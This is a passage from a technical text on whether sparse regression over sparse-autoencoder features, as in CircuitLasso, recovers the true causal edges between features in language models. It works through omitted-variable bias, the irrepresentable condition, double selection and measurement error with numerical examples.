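### One prompt or a population

For an edit $\Delta$, the effect on a single prompt $x$ and the average effect are

$$\tau(x) = F(H_x + \Delta) - F(H_x), \qquad \bar\tau = E_x[\tau(x)].$$

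A regression pools many inputs, so CircuitLasso produces one population-level diagram for a whole dataset. An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who introduced this kind of graph, define the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t}(x) = a_s(x)\, w_{s \to t}(x),$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on that prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is its direct influence per unit. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from features for the name to features for basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. A population diagram could contain all these edges, but among edges for every other subject in the data, and it wouldn't show which were at work on this prompt.

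A population coefficient $\beta$ can be used in place of $w_{s \to t}$ only if $w_{s \to t}$ is the same on all prompts. Yin and colleagues rely on this assumption when they explain a single sentence by multiplying a coefficient by the feature's activation. Attention violates it, because the prompt determines which tokens a head attends to. If $w_{s \to t}$ is $+1$ on half the prompts and $-1$ on the other half, the regression coefficient will typically be near zero. The average interventional effect will also be zero, so the two agree even though the edge is strong on every prompt.

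Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider prompts about which of two animals is bigger. A component that merely favours common words will affect the answer, but if the dataset also includes prompts about which animal is smaller, its signed effects cancel, leaving the components that carry information about animals. Averaging absolute effects would keep both kinds of component.

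Circuits vary with the prompt, even within one task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the text named the giver or the recipient first. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by surface wording instead. One GPT-2 attention head that copies the answer appeared in both clusters but received very different input in each. It relied on a signal that marks the second item of a pair when the answer was the second name, and on broader cues about sentence structure otherwise.

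Circuits for the same task can differ greatly between sets of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports almost no overlap between GPT-2 small's circuits for two templates of a subject–verb agreement task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested a circuit for recalling the first entity in a prompt. Its faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, was 0.93, but fell to 0.27 on prompts about the eighth entity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), however, found a shared core in graphs for concepts such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts, the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

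A single population coefficient can sometimes work even when prompts use different circuits. If a feature is inactive on half the prompts, its edges contribute nothing there, so the same coefficient can apply to every prompt. A single coefficient becomes a problem when the feature is active on all the prompts but the later component depends on it only on some.

One can also build a population diagram out of per-prompt ones, and the pooling rule then decides what it means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the per-prompt circuits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools a feature's scores $\Phi(p)$ over $m$ phrasings of the same fact with a power mean,

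$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi(p)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three. With $\rho = 1/2$, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the first feature ranks higher. With $\rho = 2$, the scores are 1 and 2, so the second ranks higher. Neither setting estimates the average effect $\bar\tau$, which requires a plain signed mean.

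### One token position or all of them

A feature has a separate activation $z_\tau$ at every token position $\tau$. If $T$ is the set of positions to edit, and $d^{(\tau)}$ is the feature's direction placed at position $\tau$, the effect of ablation is

$$F\Big(H - \sum_{\tau \in T} z_\tau\, d^{(\tau)}\Big) - F(H).$$

The set $T$ may contain only the final token, where the model predicts the next word, or all tokens. Guo and colleagues fitted regressions on the final token and compared them with ablations at nearly all positions. In GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable first-order effect where the regression predicted none or almost none. Almost all of these features were never active at the final token, so the regression could not detect them.

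Methods that give each edge a single score have to combine effects across positions. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate when all prompts follow one template, and otherwise sum over positions before averaging over prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that positive and negative effects can cancel in a sum, so an important component can get a score near zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured this on prompts that contain a repeated sequence, and found that cancellation removed 7 to 13% of the total. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, sums over positions only after building the graph, because otherwise the graph would leave out any source whose contributions cancel.

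### What a CircuitLasso edge measures

CircuitLasso averages features over tokens, so an edge relates the sentence average of one feature to the sentence average of another. Very different edits can change the first average by the same amount. For example, an activation of 1.6 at one of eight tokens gives the same average as an activation of 0.2 at all eight, but a later feature that responds only to values above 1 would become active only in the first case. The position of the edit also matters, because an edit to an early token can affect all later tokens, while an edit to the last token affects only that token.

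Regressing only on the preceding layer also changes what an edge means. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ from the first example are in layers 1, 2 and 3, and the layers' dictionaries contain no other features, the diagram has an edge of 0.5 from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and an edge of 1.15 from $x_2$ to $y$. Multiplying along the chain gives 0.575 for the influence of $x_1$ on $y$, whereas the total effect is 0.8 and the direct effect is 0.3.

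The residual stream can correct this, because CircuitLasso's feature diagram uses the full output of each layer, which still carries $x_1$ unless layer 2 has erased it. If the layer-2 dictionary has a feature for this copy of $x_1$, the regression includes both the copy and $x_2$ and gives them coefficients of 0.3 and 1.0. The two chains from $x_1$ then add up to $1 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.8$, the correct total. If the dictionary misses the copy, so that $x_1$ ends up in the reconstruction error, the coefficient on $x_2$ returns to 1.15. Even when the dictionary captures the copy, many strong edges will join copies of one concept, like the chain of "-self" features in layers 8 to 12, and may reflect the stream carrying information forward rather than any new computation.

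Between neighbouring layers, the direct and total effects are the same because the diagram has no nodes in between. The corresponding intervention shifts one feature across a sentence while holding the layer's other features and the reconstruction error fixed. The effect is the resulting change in the later feature's sentence average after running the next layer, averaged over the same sentences as the regression. Ablating the feature at one token and measuring the next-word probability estimates a different quantity, so a mismatch there would not show that the edge is wrong.

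## Under what conditions does sparse regression recover the true influence?

A regression coefficient equals the effect of an intervention when four conditions hold. The researcher must know the order in which the variables influence each other. The regression must include every common cause of the earlier and the later feature. The fitted equation must have the right form. The earlier features must also vary independently enough for the data to separate their effects. In a transformer, the order is fully known, and the common causes are closer to fully observable than in nearly any system an economist or biologist studies. Most problems come from an equation with the wrong form or from earlier features that vary too closely together. The Lasso also requires further conditions.

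### Order

A transformer's architecture determines the direction of every edge, as CircuitLasso assumes. Two features from the same SAE are both computed from the same activation, so neither causes the other, and CircuitLasso rightly allows no edge between them.

The order of computation can differ from the order of the events that the features describe. Yin and colleagues' diagram of GPT-2 small has an edge from a layer-8 feature for eating food to a layer-9 feature for hunger. They describe this path as anti-causal from a human perspective, because people usually get hungry before they eat. The edge is still consistent with the order of computation in GPT-2, since layer 8 runs before layer 9.

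### Common causes

Anyone who estimates the effect of a policy on crime has to worry about causes that nobody recorded. A network has no such outside causes. Let $H_\ell$ be the complete residual stream after layer $\ell$, at every token position. Any feature computed later is a fixed function of it,

$$g = F(H_\ell),$$

because the weights inside $F$ don't change. Something in layer 2 can influence layer 10 only by way of the stream after layer 9, so a regression that included all of $H_9$ in the right form would leave no hidden common cause.

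Hidden causes therefore enter only through what the researcher leaves out of $H_\ell$. One omission is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. An SAE splits an activation into features and a reconstruction error $e$, so $h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$. Suppose a later quantity is linear in the activation, $g = w\cdot h$. Then

$$g = w\cdot b + \sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\, f_i + w\cdot e.$$

Raising feature $i$ by one unit has an effect of $w\cdot d_i$. Regressing on the features recovers this value if $w\cdot e$ is uncorrelated with them. If $e$ contains a concept that the dictionary lacks and that tends to occur with feature $i$, the coefficient also includes that concept's influence, so feature $i$ can get an edge even when $w\cdot d_i$ is zero.

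Yin and colleagues write that contributions from outside the model end up in the residual term, but this is true only of the part that is uncorrelated with the features. Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with every feature in the regression, so the correlated part goes into the coefficients.

Leaving out token positions has a similar effect. A regression that uses only the final token omits everything that attention brings in from earlier tokens. Averaging over tokens would be harmless if a later feature were the same linear function of the features at its own position everywhere, since then the averages would obey the same equation:

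$$\bar g = c + \sum_i w_i \bar f_i.$$

Attention gives each token a weight that depends on the prompt, so two sentences with the same average feature activations in one layer can have different averages in the next. The arrangement of features across tokens then acts as a cause that the regression omits.

### The exact result for a linear target

Suppose the regression includes everything that matters, collected in a vector $x$, and the target is exactly linear in it, $y = c + \beta\cdot x$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $x$, then

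$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \Sigma\beta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$$

whenever $\Sigma$ has full rank, meaning that no combination of the predictors stays constant across the inputs. Least squares then returns the exact weights. Because the target is linear everywhere, $\beta_j$ is also the effect of raising $x_j$ by one unit with the other predictors fixed.

A deterministic network needs very little data for this. With $p$ predictors, $p + 1$ inputs are enough if their differences span all $p$ dimensions. Take $y = 0.3\,x_1 + 1.0\,x_2$ and record three inputs, $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0.9)$ and $(2, 2.1)$. The outputs are 0, 1.2 and 2.7, which gives two equations for the two weights $a$ and $b$:

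$$a + 0.9\,b = 1.2, \qquad 2a + 2.1\,b = 2.7.$$

The only solution is $a = 0.3$ and $b = 1$ even though the two predictors have a correlation of 0.997, so strong correlation alone is not a problem here.

It does harm once the linear equation is slightly wrong. Suppose a slight nonlinearity in the network raises the last output from 2.7 to 2.73. The solution becomes $a = 0.21$ and $b = 1.1$, so an error of about 1% in one output reduces the smaller weight by 30%. The gap between the network and its best linear description, which Yin and colleagues call linearization error, has the same effect on a regression as measurement noise.

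### Nonlinear targets

A wrong functional form can also create edges. Suppose a later quantity is $y = x_1^2$, and a second feature $x_2$ has no influence on it but is active only when $x_1$ is strong:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y = x_1^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

If these three inputs are equally common, least squares gives $y = x_1 + 2x_2$, which fits all three perfectly. The order is right, no cause is missing and the covariance has full rank, yet the irrelevant feature $x_2$ gets the larger coefficient because it accounts for the curvature that a linear term in $x_1$ can't capture. It also correlates slightly more strongly with $y$ than $x_1$ does (0.97 against 0.96), so a Lasso on rescaled predictors would select it first.

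Following classical results in statistics, Guo and colleagues show that if the activations are Gaussian with a full-rank covariance, the regression slopes equal the average gradient of the function, even when the function is nonlinear. An irrelevant variable has a gradient of zero, so its coefficient is also zero.

Neykov, Liu and Cai (2015), in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models*, extend this to the Lasso. Their models have a response that depends on the predictors only through one weighted sum, $y = f(\beta\cdot x, \varepsilon)$, with an unknown function $f$ and possibly some independent noise $\varepsilon$. With Gaussian predictors, and $\beta$ scaled so that $\beta\cdot x$ has variance 1, the least-squares coefficients are

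$$c_0\,\beta, \qquad c_0 = E[\,y\,(\beta\cdot x)\,].$$

All the weights change by the same factor, so zeros stay zero. If $f$ is ReLU, for example, $c_0$ is one half. The Lasso finds the right predictors if $c_0$ isn't zero, the sample is large enough and the covariance meets the irrepresentable condition described below.

An SAE encoder has this form because it applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the activation, but attention doesn't because it multiplies one function of the activations by another. The more serious obstacle is the Gaussian assumption. SAE features are never negative and are usually zero, and most are still zero after averaging over a sentence. *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (2015) proves a related result for Gaussian data and leaves open how far it extends to other distributions. It notes that no universal extension is possible when the coefficients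 are extremely sparse, as they are meant to be in a wiring diagram.

### More features than sentences

The sample that CircuitLasso used for GPT-2 small does not meet the full-rank condition. The differences between $n$ recorded inputs span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so the 8,551 sentences leave at least 24,218 of the 32,768 dimensions of possible coefficients undetermined. This would be true even if GPT-2 were perfectly linear. For example, if a feature is inactive in every sentence, the Lasso gives it no edges, whatever its influence would be in other text.

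The penalty usually narrows the choice to a single solution. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that there is always a solution with at most as many nonzero coefficients as there are inputs, and that the solution is unique with probability one if the predictors have a continuous joint distribution. So each later feature in the GPT-2 diagram needs at most 8,551 parents. But SAE features don't have a continuous distribution, because so many of their values are exactly zero. If two features are active only in the same single sentence, rescaling them to equal length makes them identical, and the solution is no longer unique. Even a unique solution may be wrong, because its selection depends on the penalty.

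The shortage of sentences is partly a result of using features as predictors. GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 768 coordinates, so 8,551 sentence averages could determine a linear map from all of them. The influence of feature $i$ would then be $w\cdot d_i$, without estimating 32,768 separate coefficients, and the predictors would include the reconstruction error. ReSAE's affine map between layers is a fit of this kind. This approach still requires the target to be linear, and it loses its advantage if the regression keeps token positions separate, because a 12-token sentence has 9,216 coordinates, more than the number of sentences.

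### Edits in directions the data never vary

Guo and colleagues turn this problem into a general result, their Proposition 1. Let $V$ be the set of directions spanned by the differences between recorded activations. Choose a direction $\zeta$ perpendicular to all of $V$ and a recorded activation $x_1$, and change the network's response from $F$ to

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero on every recorded activation, so the two responses produce the same data. But it changes the average effect of an edit with average $\bar u$ by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$. If $\bar u$ has any component outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this change any real number.

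For the network with two identical coordinates, every function

$$F_t(H) = H_2 + t\,(H_1 - H_2)$$

agrees with the recordings. Adding 1 to $H_1$ changes the output by $t$, which could be −5 as easily as 0 or 1.

Since the data are the same in each case, the result applies to anything computed from them, including correlations, rank tests, Lasso coefficients and nonlinear fits. Assuming a smooth response doesn't help either, because the added term is linear and smoothness can't rule it out.

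In practice, edits often move activations outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group in their evaluation had at most eleven prompts, so its activations varied in at most ten dimensions. The median share of a steering edit's length that lay outside those dimensions was nearly 100%.

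More text would reduce that share, because a small sample can miss directions in which the network's activations do vary, but it would not help with exact copies. Adding random perturbations to the activations would separate them, but that is an intervention. One backward pass per prompt also supplies the missing information, because the gradient depends on the network's weights as well as its recorded activations. Proposition 1 limits only what can be learned from the recordings, and the network itself can be fully inspected.

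### What sparsity adds

Assuming sparsity can, in principle, get around Proposition 1. The proof requires that adding any linear term to a plausible response gives another plausible response. If we know that each later feature has only a few parents, we can rule out most of those additions, so sparsity can make up for some of the missing variation.

Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, review the case without noise, which fits a deterministic network. Among all the coefficients that fit the data exactly, the method picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. It finds the true coefficients if and only if the data have the restricted null space property. Let $S$ be the set of true parents. The property requires that every nonzero change $\delta$ that leaves the predictions unchanged satisfies

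$$\sum_{j \notin S} |\delta_j| > \sum_{j \in S} |\delta_j|.$$

In words, switching from true parents to false ones without changing the fit must always cost more than it saves.

Two of their examples need only one recorded input and two predictors. Only the second predictor affects the output, with a true weight of $b = 3$. If the predictors have the values 1 and 2, the output is 6. Fitting this output takes a weight of 6 on the first predictor or 3 on the second, and the method correctly selects the second because it favors the smaller weight. If the values are 2 and 1, the output is 3. The first predictor now needs a weight of only 1.5, while the second still needs 3, so the method selects the wrong one. CircuitLasso rescales its predictors to equal length, which would produce a tie in both examples.

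The number of sentences is a smaller obstacle than it looked. For independent Gaussian predictors, Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, finds that the Lasso reliably identifies $s$ true parents among $p$ candidates once the number of inputs exceeds about

$$2s\log(p - s) + s + 1.$$

SAE features are correlated, which makes recovery harder. If they were independent, the GPT-2 sample of 8,551 inputs would be enough to identify the parents of a later feature among 32,768 candidates, as long as it had no more than about 390 of them. The sample could then support quite a dense diagram.

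### The irrepresentable condition

In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) identified the kind of correlation that misleads the Lasso. Divide the predictors into the true parents, group 1, and the irrelevant ones, group 2. Let $C_{11}$ be the covariance matrix of the true parents and $C_{21}$ the covariances of the irrelevant predictors with them. The irrepresentable condition is

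$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_1)\,\right| < 1$$

for every irrelevant predictor. To check it, one regresses an irrelevant predictor on the true parents, flips the sign of each coefficient whose parent has a negative effect, and adds them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu prove that if it stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the Lasso finds exactly the right predictors with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate, given a suitable penalty. If the condition fails, no choice of penalty achieves this.

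Their main example has three predictors. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $e$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$y = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e.$$

The third predictor also has variance 1, and changing it has no effect on $y$. Its coefficients on the true parents add up to $\tfrac{4}{3}$, so the condition fails. Zhao and Yu use weights of 2 and 3 and add noise to $y$, but the mechanism is the same.

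Suppose we now minimise the mean squared error plus $\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$, starting with a large $\lambda$ and reducing it. A predictor enters the model when its covariance with the residual reaches $\lambda/2$. Initially, these covariances are 1 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ and $\tfrac{4}{3}$ for $x_3$, which correlates with both parts of $y$. The irrelevant predictor $x_3$ therefore enters first, at $\lambda = \tfrac{8}{3}$, and is the only predictor in the model until $\lambda = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Below that value, the solution is $a_1 = a_2 = 1 - 1.5\lambda$ and $a_3 = 1.5\lambda$.

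| Penalty $\lambda$ | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | Coefficient of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The false edge disappears only when the penalty is zero. Suppose we start from the true coefficients and raise the weight of $x_3$ by a small amount $\delta$ while lowering the other two by $\tfrac{2}{3}\delta$ each. The sum of absolute coefficients falls by $\tfrac{1}{3}\delta$, and the mean squared error rises by $\tfrac{1}{9}\delta^2$. For any positive penalty weight, a small enough $\delta$ therefore reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. These are population values and there is no noise, so more data would not remove the false edge. Ordinary least squares would recover the true coefficients here because the covariance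 has full rank.

The signs matter too. If $y$ were $x_2 - x_1$, the total for $x_3$ would be zero, and the Lasso would leave $x_3$ out at any penalty small enough to include the true predictors.

A feature dictionary could easily contain a feature like $x_3$. For example, a broad feature for family members might be active whenever the "mother" feature or the "father" feature is. If a later feature depends on the two narrow features, the Lasso will tend to draw an edge from the broad one instead.

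How often the condition holds depends strongly on the number of parents. With a single parent, it always holds unless another predictor is a perfect copy of that parent. Sparse regression is therefore more likely to recover edges between copies of one concept in neighbouring layers, such as the "-self" chain in GPT-2, when the later copy depends only on the earlier one. The condition also holds if the predictors form independent blocks and it holds within each block, so small clusters of related features don't necessarily prevent recovery in the rest of the diagram. With $q$ parents, correlations below $1/(2q-1)$ are sufficient, but this limit is only about 0.05 for ten parents.

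Zhao and Yu also drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes and counted how many met the condition. With 32 predictors and 4 true parents, 83.1% met it. With 256 predictors, 19.5% met it when there were 32 parents, and none did when there were 64. Real feature correlations aren't random matrices, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what happens with 32,768 features. Checking the condition on real data also requires already knowing the true parents and the signs of their effects.

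The absence of noise in a network doesn't remove the need for the condition. According to *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008), the condition is necessary and sufficient for selecting the right variables even with zero noise.

*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the estimated coefficients can approach the true values in squared error even when the irrepresentable condition fails and the set of selected predictors is wrong. In the table, every coefficient at $\lambda = 0.02$ is within 0.03 of the truth, but there are three edges instead of two. Discarding coefficients below 0.1 would remove the extra edge. In this example, at least, the weights are more trustworthy than the set of edges, although Yin and colleagues recommend emphasizing which edges exist rather than their weights.

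### The minimum-size condition

The irrepresentable condition protects against false edges, but the true coefficients must also be large enough for the Lasso to detect the real ones. With uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, the Lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than $\lambda/2$ in magnitude to zero. If $\lambda = 0.2$, true weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.9, 0.2 and 0, so the third edge is missing. When predictors are correlated, the true coefficients must be larger, and Gauraha and Parui show that the required size grows with the number of true parents.

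Zhao and Yu impose a similar minimum in their results for large numbers of predictors. It can shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the estimation noise does. If a later feature depends slightly on each of hundreds of earlier ones, a sparse diagram will miss most of them, however important they are together. A lighter penalty would recover more of these edges but also admit more false ones.

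### Double selection

Often a researcher wants to know about only one edge. In that case there is a better procedure than reading the coefficient off a Lasso. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, developed it for economists who want the effect of one policy and have many possible control variables. Their model has two equations,

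$$y = \alpha d + g(z) + \zeta, \qquad d = m(z) + v,$$

where $d$ is the variable of interest, $\alpha$ its effect, $z$ the controls, and $\zeta$ and $v$ the parts that the controls leave unexplained. For a wiring diagram, $d$ would be one earlier feature, $y$ a later feature, and $z$ the other features in the earlier layer.

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a Lasso that predicts $d$ from the controls, and note which controls it selects.
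2. Fit a Lasso that predicts $y$ from the controls, and note which it selects.
3. Regress $y$ on $d$ and all the controls from both lists, using ordinary least squares.

The last step has no penalty, so it doesn't shrink $\alpha$ or shift weight between it and other coefficients. The first step is meant to find controls closely related to $d$. Leaving out such a control causes a large bias even if its effect on $y$ is modest, and a Lasso for $y$ can easily miss it because $d$ already predicts most of what the control would add.

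For the irrelevant predictor $x_3$, with $\lambda = 0.4$, the plain Lasso gives a coefficient of 0.6. A researcher might instead keep $x_3$ in the model without a penalty, let the Lasso choose controls by how well they predict $y$, and refit. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a covariance of only $\tfrac{1}{9}$ with what remains of $y$, below the threshold of 0.2, so the Lasso selects neither. The refitted coefficient on $x_3$ is $\tfrac{4}{3}$, even further from the correct value of 0. Double selection first predicts $x_3$ from the controls. Both have a covariance of $\tfrac{2}{3}$ with $x_3$, so both are selected, and the final regression gives $x_3$ a coefficient of 0.

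In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, Belloni and colleagues found that when they selected controls only by their relation to $y$, the distribution of estimates had two separate peaks, far from the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume. With double selection, the distribution was close to a bell curve. They also reanalysed John Donohue and Steven Levitt's study of whether abortion reduced crime in the United States, which had used eight controls. Double selection picked eight to fourteen, depending on the type of crime, and the most important addition was each state's initial abortion rate. With these controls, the estimated effect became too imprecise to support a conclusion.

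Double selection tolerates some mistakes in choosing controls, but it requires that a small number $s$ of controls be enough to approximate both equations and that $s^2\log^2(p)/n$ be close to zero. For the GPT-2 data this quantity reaches 1 at about nine controls, so the theory gives little support for using the method when a feature has dozens of close relatives in its layer. There must also be variation in $d$ that the controls don't explain. The two identical coordinates have no such variation, so no choice of controls can separate them.

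The method also takes too much computation to use on a whole diagram. Each pair of layers would need about 32,768 Lassos within the earlier layer, another 32,768 from the earlier layer to the later one, and then a billion small regressions, one for each possible edge. Checking only the few dozen edges someone wants to rely on is quite feasible.

### Is a real influence enough to give a nonzero coefficient?

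Yin and colleagues base their skeleton on the argument that a real dependency has a "generically nonzero" coefficient, meaning it is zero only by exact coincidence.

Some exceptions don't depend on coincidence. *Finite-Smoothing Efficiency and Inference in Single-Index Models* (2026) notes that with Gaussian predictors centred on zero, any symmetric response has a coefficient of zero. For $y = x^2$, $x$ and $-x$ give the same response, so the best straight line is flat. SAE features are never negative, which makes perfect symmetry unlikely, so the authors' argument is reasonable on this point. But a nonzero coefficient may still be small enough for the penalty to set it to zero.

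The same reasoning applies to false edges, which is a larger problem. In a correctly specified linear model, an irrelevant feature has a coefficient of exactly zero. If the model has the wrong form or omits a common cause, its coefficient could also be zero only by coincidence. In the example with $y = x_1^2$, the real influence gets a coefficient of 1 and the false one gets 2.

Yin and colleagues add that the Lasso still selects the right predictors when the linear model is moderately wrong. Neykov and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this for Gaussian predictors that meet the irrepresentable condition, but SAE features are not Gaussian and may well fail that condition too.

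They also fitted a nonlinear version of CircuitLasso, which gave essentially the same skeleton. This is evidence that assuming linearity did little harm in their tests. But both versions use the same recordings and omit the same variables, so a missing common cause or an exact copy could cause the same errors in both.

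## What makes a regression coefficient differ from the interventional effect?

A missing common cause is the easiest source of error to work out by hand. Let $u$ and $e$ be independent with variance 1, and let

$$x = u + e, \qquad y = 0.2\,x + u.$$

Raising $x$ by one unit while $u$ stays the same raises $y$ by 0.2. A diagram with a node for $x$ but none for $u$ gives the edge a much larger weight:

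$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{0.2 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 0.7.$$

For each unit increase in $x$, $u$ tends to be half a unit larger, and each unit of $u$ raises $y$ by one unit. The coefficient on $x$ is therefore 0.7, the true effect of 0.2 plus 0.5 from $u$.

The general formula is in Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*. Suppose the full regression gives $x$ a coefficient of $\tau$ and another feature $z$ a coefficient of $\gamma$. If $z$ is missing, the coefficient of $x$ becomes

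$$\tau + \gamma\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x^{\perp}, z^{\perp})}{\mathrm{Var}(x^{\perp})},$$

where $x^{\perp}$ and $z^{\perp}$ are what remains of $x$ and $z$ after removing everything that the other included features explain linearly. The product $\gamma\delta$ is the omitted-variable bias. It can also hide a real edge. If $y = 0.5\,x - u$, the bias is $-0.5$ and the slope is zero, so the diagram has no edge even though changing $x$ changes $y$.

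In a network, $u$ may be part of the reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues leave this error unchanged when they edit a feature, but across recorded inputs the error can rise and fall with the feature.

Sentence length is another omitted variable, and it affects all of CircuitLasso's token averages. Suppose every sentence activates two unrelated features once each, at different tokens, with a value of 1. In a sentence of $n$ tokens both averages are $1/n$, so regressing one on the other gives a slope of 1. Sentence length may contribute to the edge from "hunger/thirst" to "-self" that Yin and colleagues found in GPT-2. Including $1/n$ as a predictor would be an easy check.

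A more flexible regression doesn't remove the bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, study networks that predict medical outcomes from images such as brain scans. A patient's sex can influence the outcome through social factors and is also partly visible in the scan. If the outcome is a sum of two effects, $f_X(x) + f_Z(z)$, plus a constant and unpredictable noise, they prove that the best predictor from $x$ alone contains

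$$f_X(x) + E[f_Z(z) \mid x].$$

The second term is the omitted-variable bias, whatever the shape of the two functions. In their simulations it remained as the training set grew.

They also show that removing the correlation with $z$ after fitting the regression usually fails. In the example with $u$, the prediction from $x$ is $0.7x$. Subtracting the part of this prediction that $u$ explains leaves $0.7e$, so the slope on what remains is still 0.7 instead of 0.2. Getting 0.2 requires including $u$ in the regression from the start.

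### Measurement error

Noise in a feature's recorded value can bias the regression coefficients even when the regression includes that feature. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let $y = x_1$, so that $x_2$ has no influence on $y$. If the recorded value of $x_1$ includes independent noise with variance 1, the coefficients are 0.43 for $x_1$ and 0.29 for $x_2$. The wiring diagram then has an edge from $x_2$ to $y$ because $x_2$ carries some information about $x_1$ that the noisy recording has lost.

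With a correlation of $r$ and a noise variance of $v$, the two coefficients are

$$b_1 = \frac{1-r^2}{1+v-r^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{rv}{1+v-r^2}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Noise variance $v$ | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Between closely related features, a little noise does as much harm as a lot of noise between loosely related ones.

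A network's activations contain no random noise, but any part of a recorded value that the later feature doesn't use has the same effect as noise. For example, an SAE's encoder picks up interference from features with overlapping directions. Thresholds also introduce error. JumpReLU, a common activation function for SAEs, sets a feature to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above it (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*), so a weak signal that the network uses can be recorded as zero.

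Noise also makes a control less useful. In the example $y = 0.2x + u$, if the diagram includes a node that records $u$ plus independent noise of variance 1, the coefficient of $x$ falls only from 0.7 to 0.53. Most of the bias remains, even though the diagram now has a node labeled as the common cause.

### Feature splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE represents one concept with several narrower or overlapping features. Suppose two such features each have variance 1 and an effect of 0.5 on $y$. If their correlation is $r$, regressing $y$ on only one of them gives a coefficient of $0.5 + 0.5r$. For $r = 0.9$ this is 0.95, almost twice the effect of changing that feature alone.

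The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature varies independently of related features. It is the feature's variance divided by the part of that variance that the related features cannot predict linearly. Guo and colleagues estimated it for selected features in four language models, using the activation's component along each feature's direction. The medians were between 78 and 142, and these are probably underestimates. Typically, then, only about 1% of the variance was independent of the other feature directions.

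Including all the relatives removes the omitted-variable bias, but leaves little independent variation for separating their effects. For a sum of two effects, Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in one effect can be up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the error in the overall prediction, where $\rho$ is the largest correlation between any function of the first input and any function of the second. With $\rho = 0.99$, the factor is about 50. A regression can therefore predict a later feature well and still divide the influence wrongly among the earlier ones.

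Absorption is a particular failure in which a general feature stays inactive on some of its cases because a narrower feature has taken them over. Imagine a feature for words that start with S that is inactive on "snake", where a "snake" feature is active instead. A later feature responds to every word that starts with S, and an "animal" feature has no influence on it:

| Word | "Starts with S" feature | "Animal" feature | Later feature |
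|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| snake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

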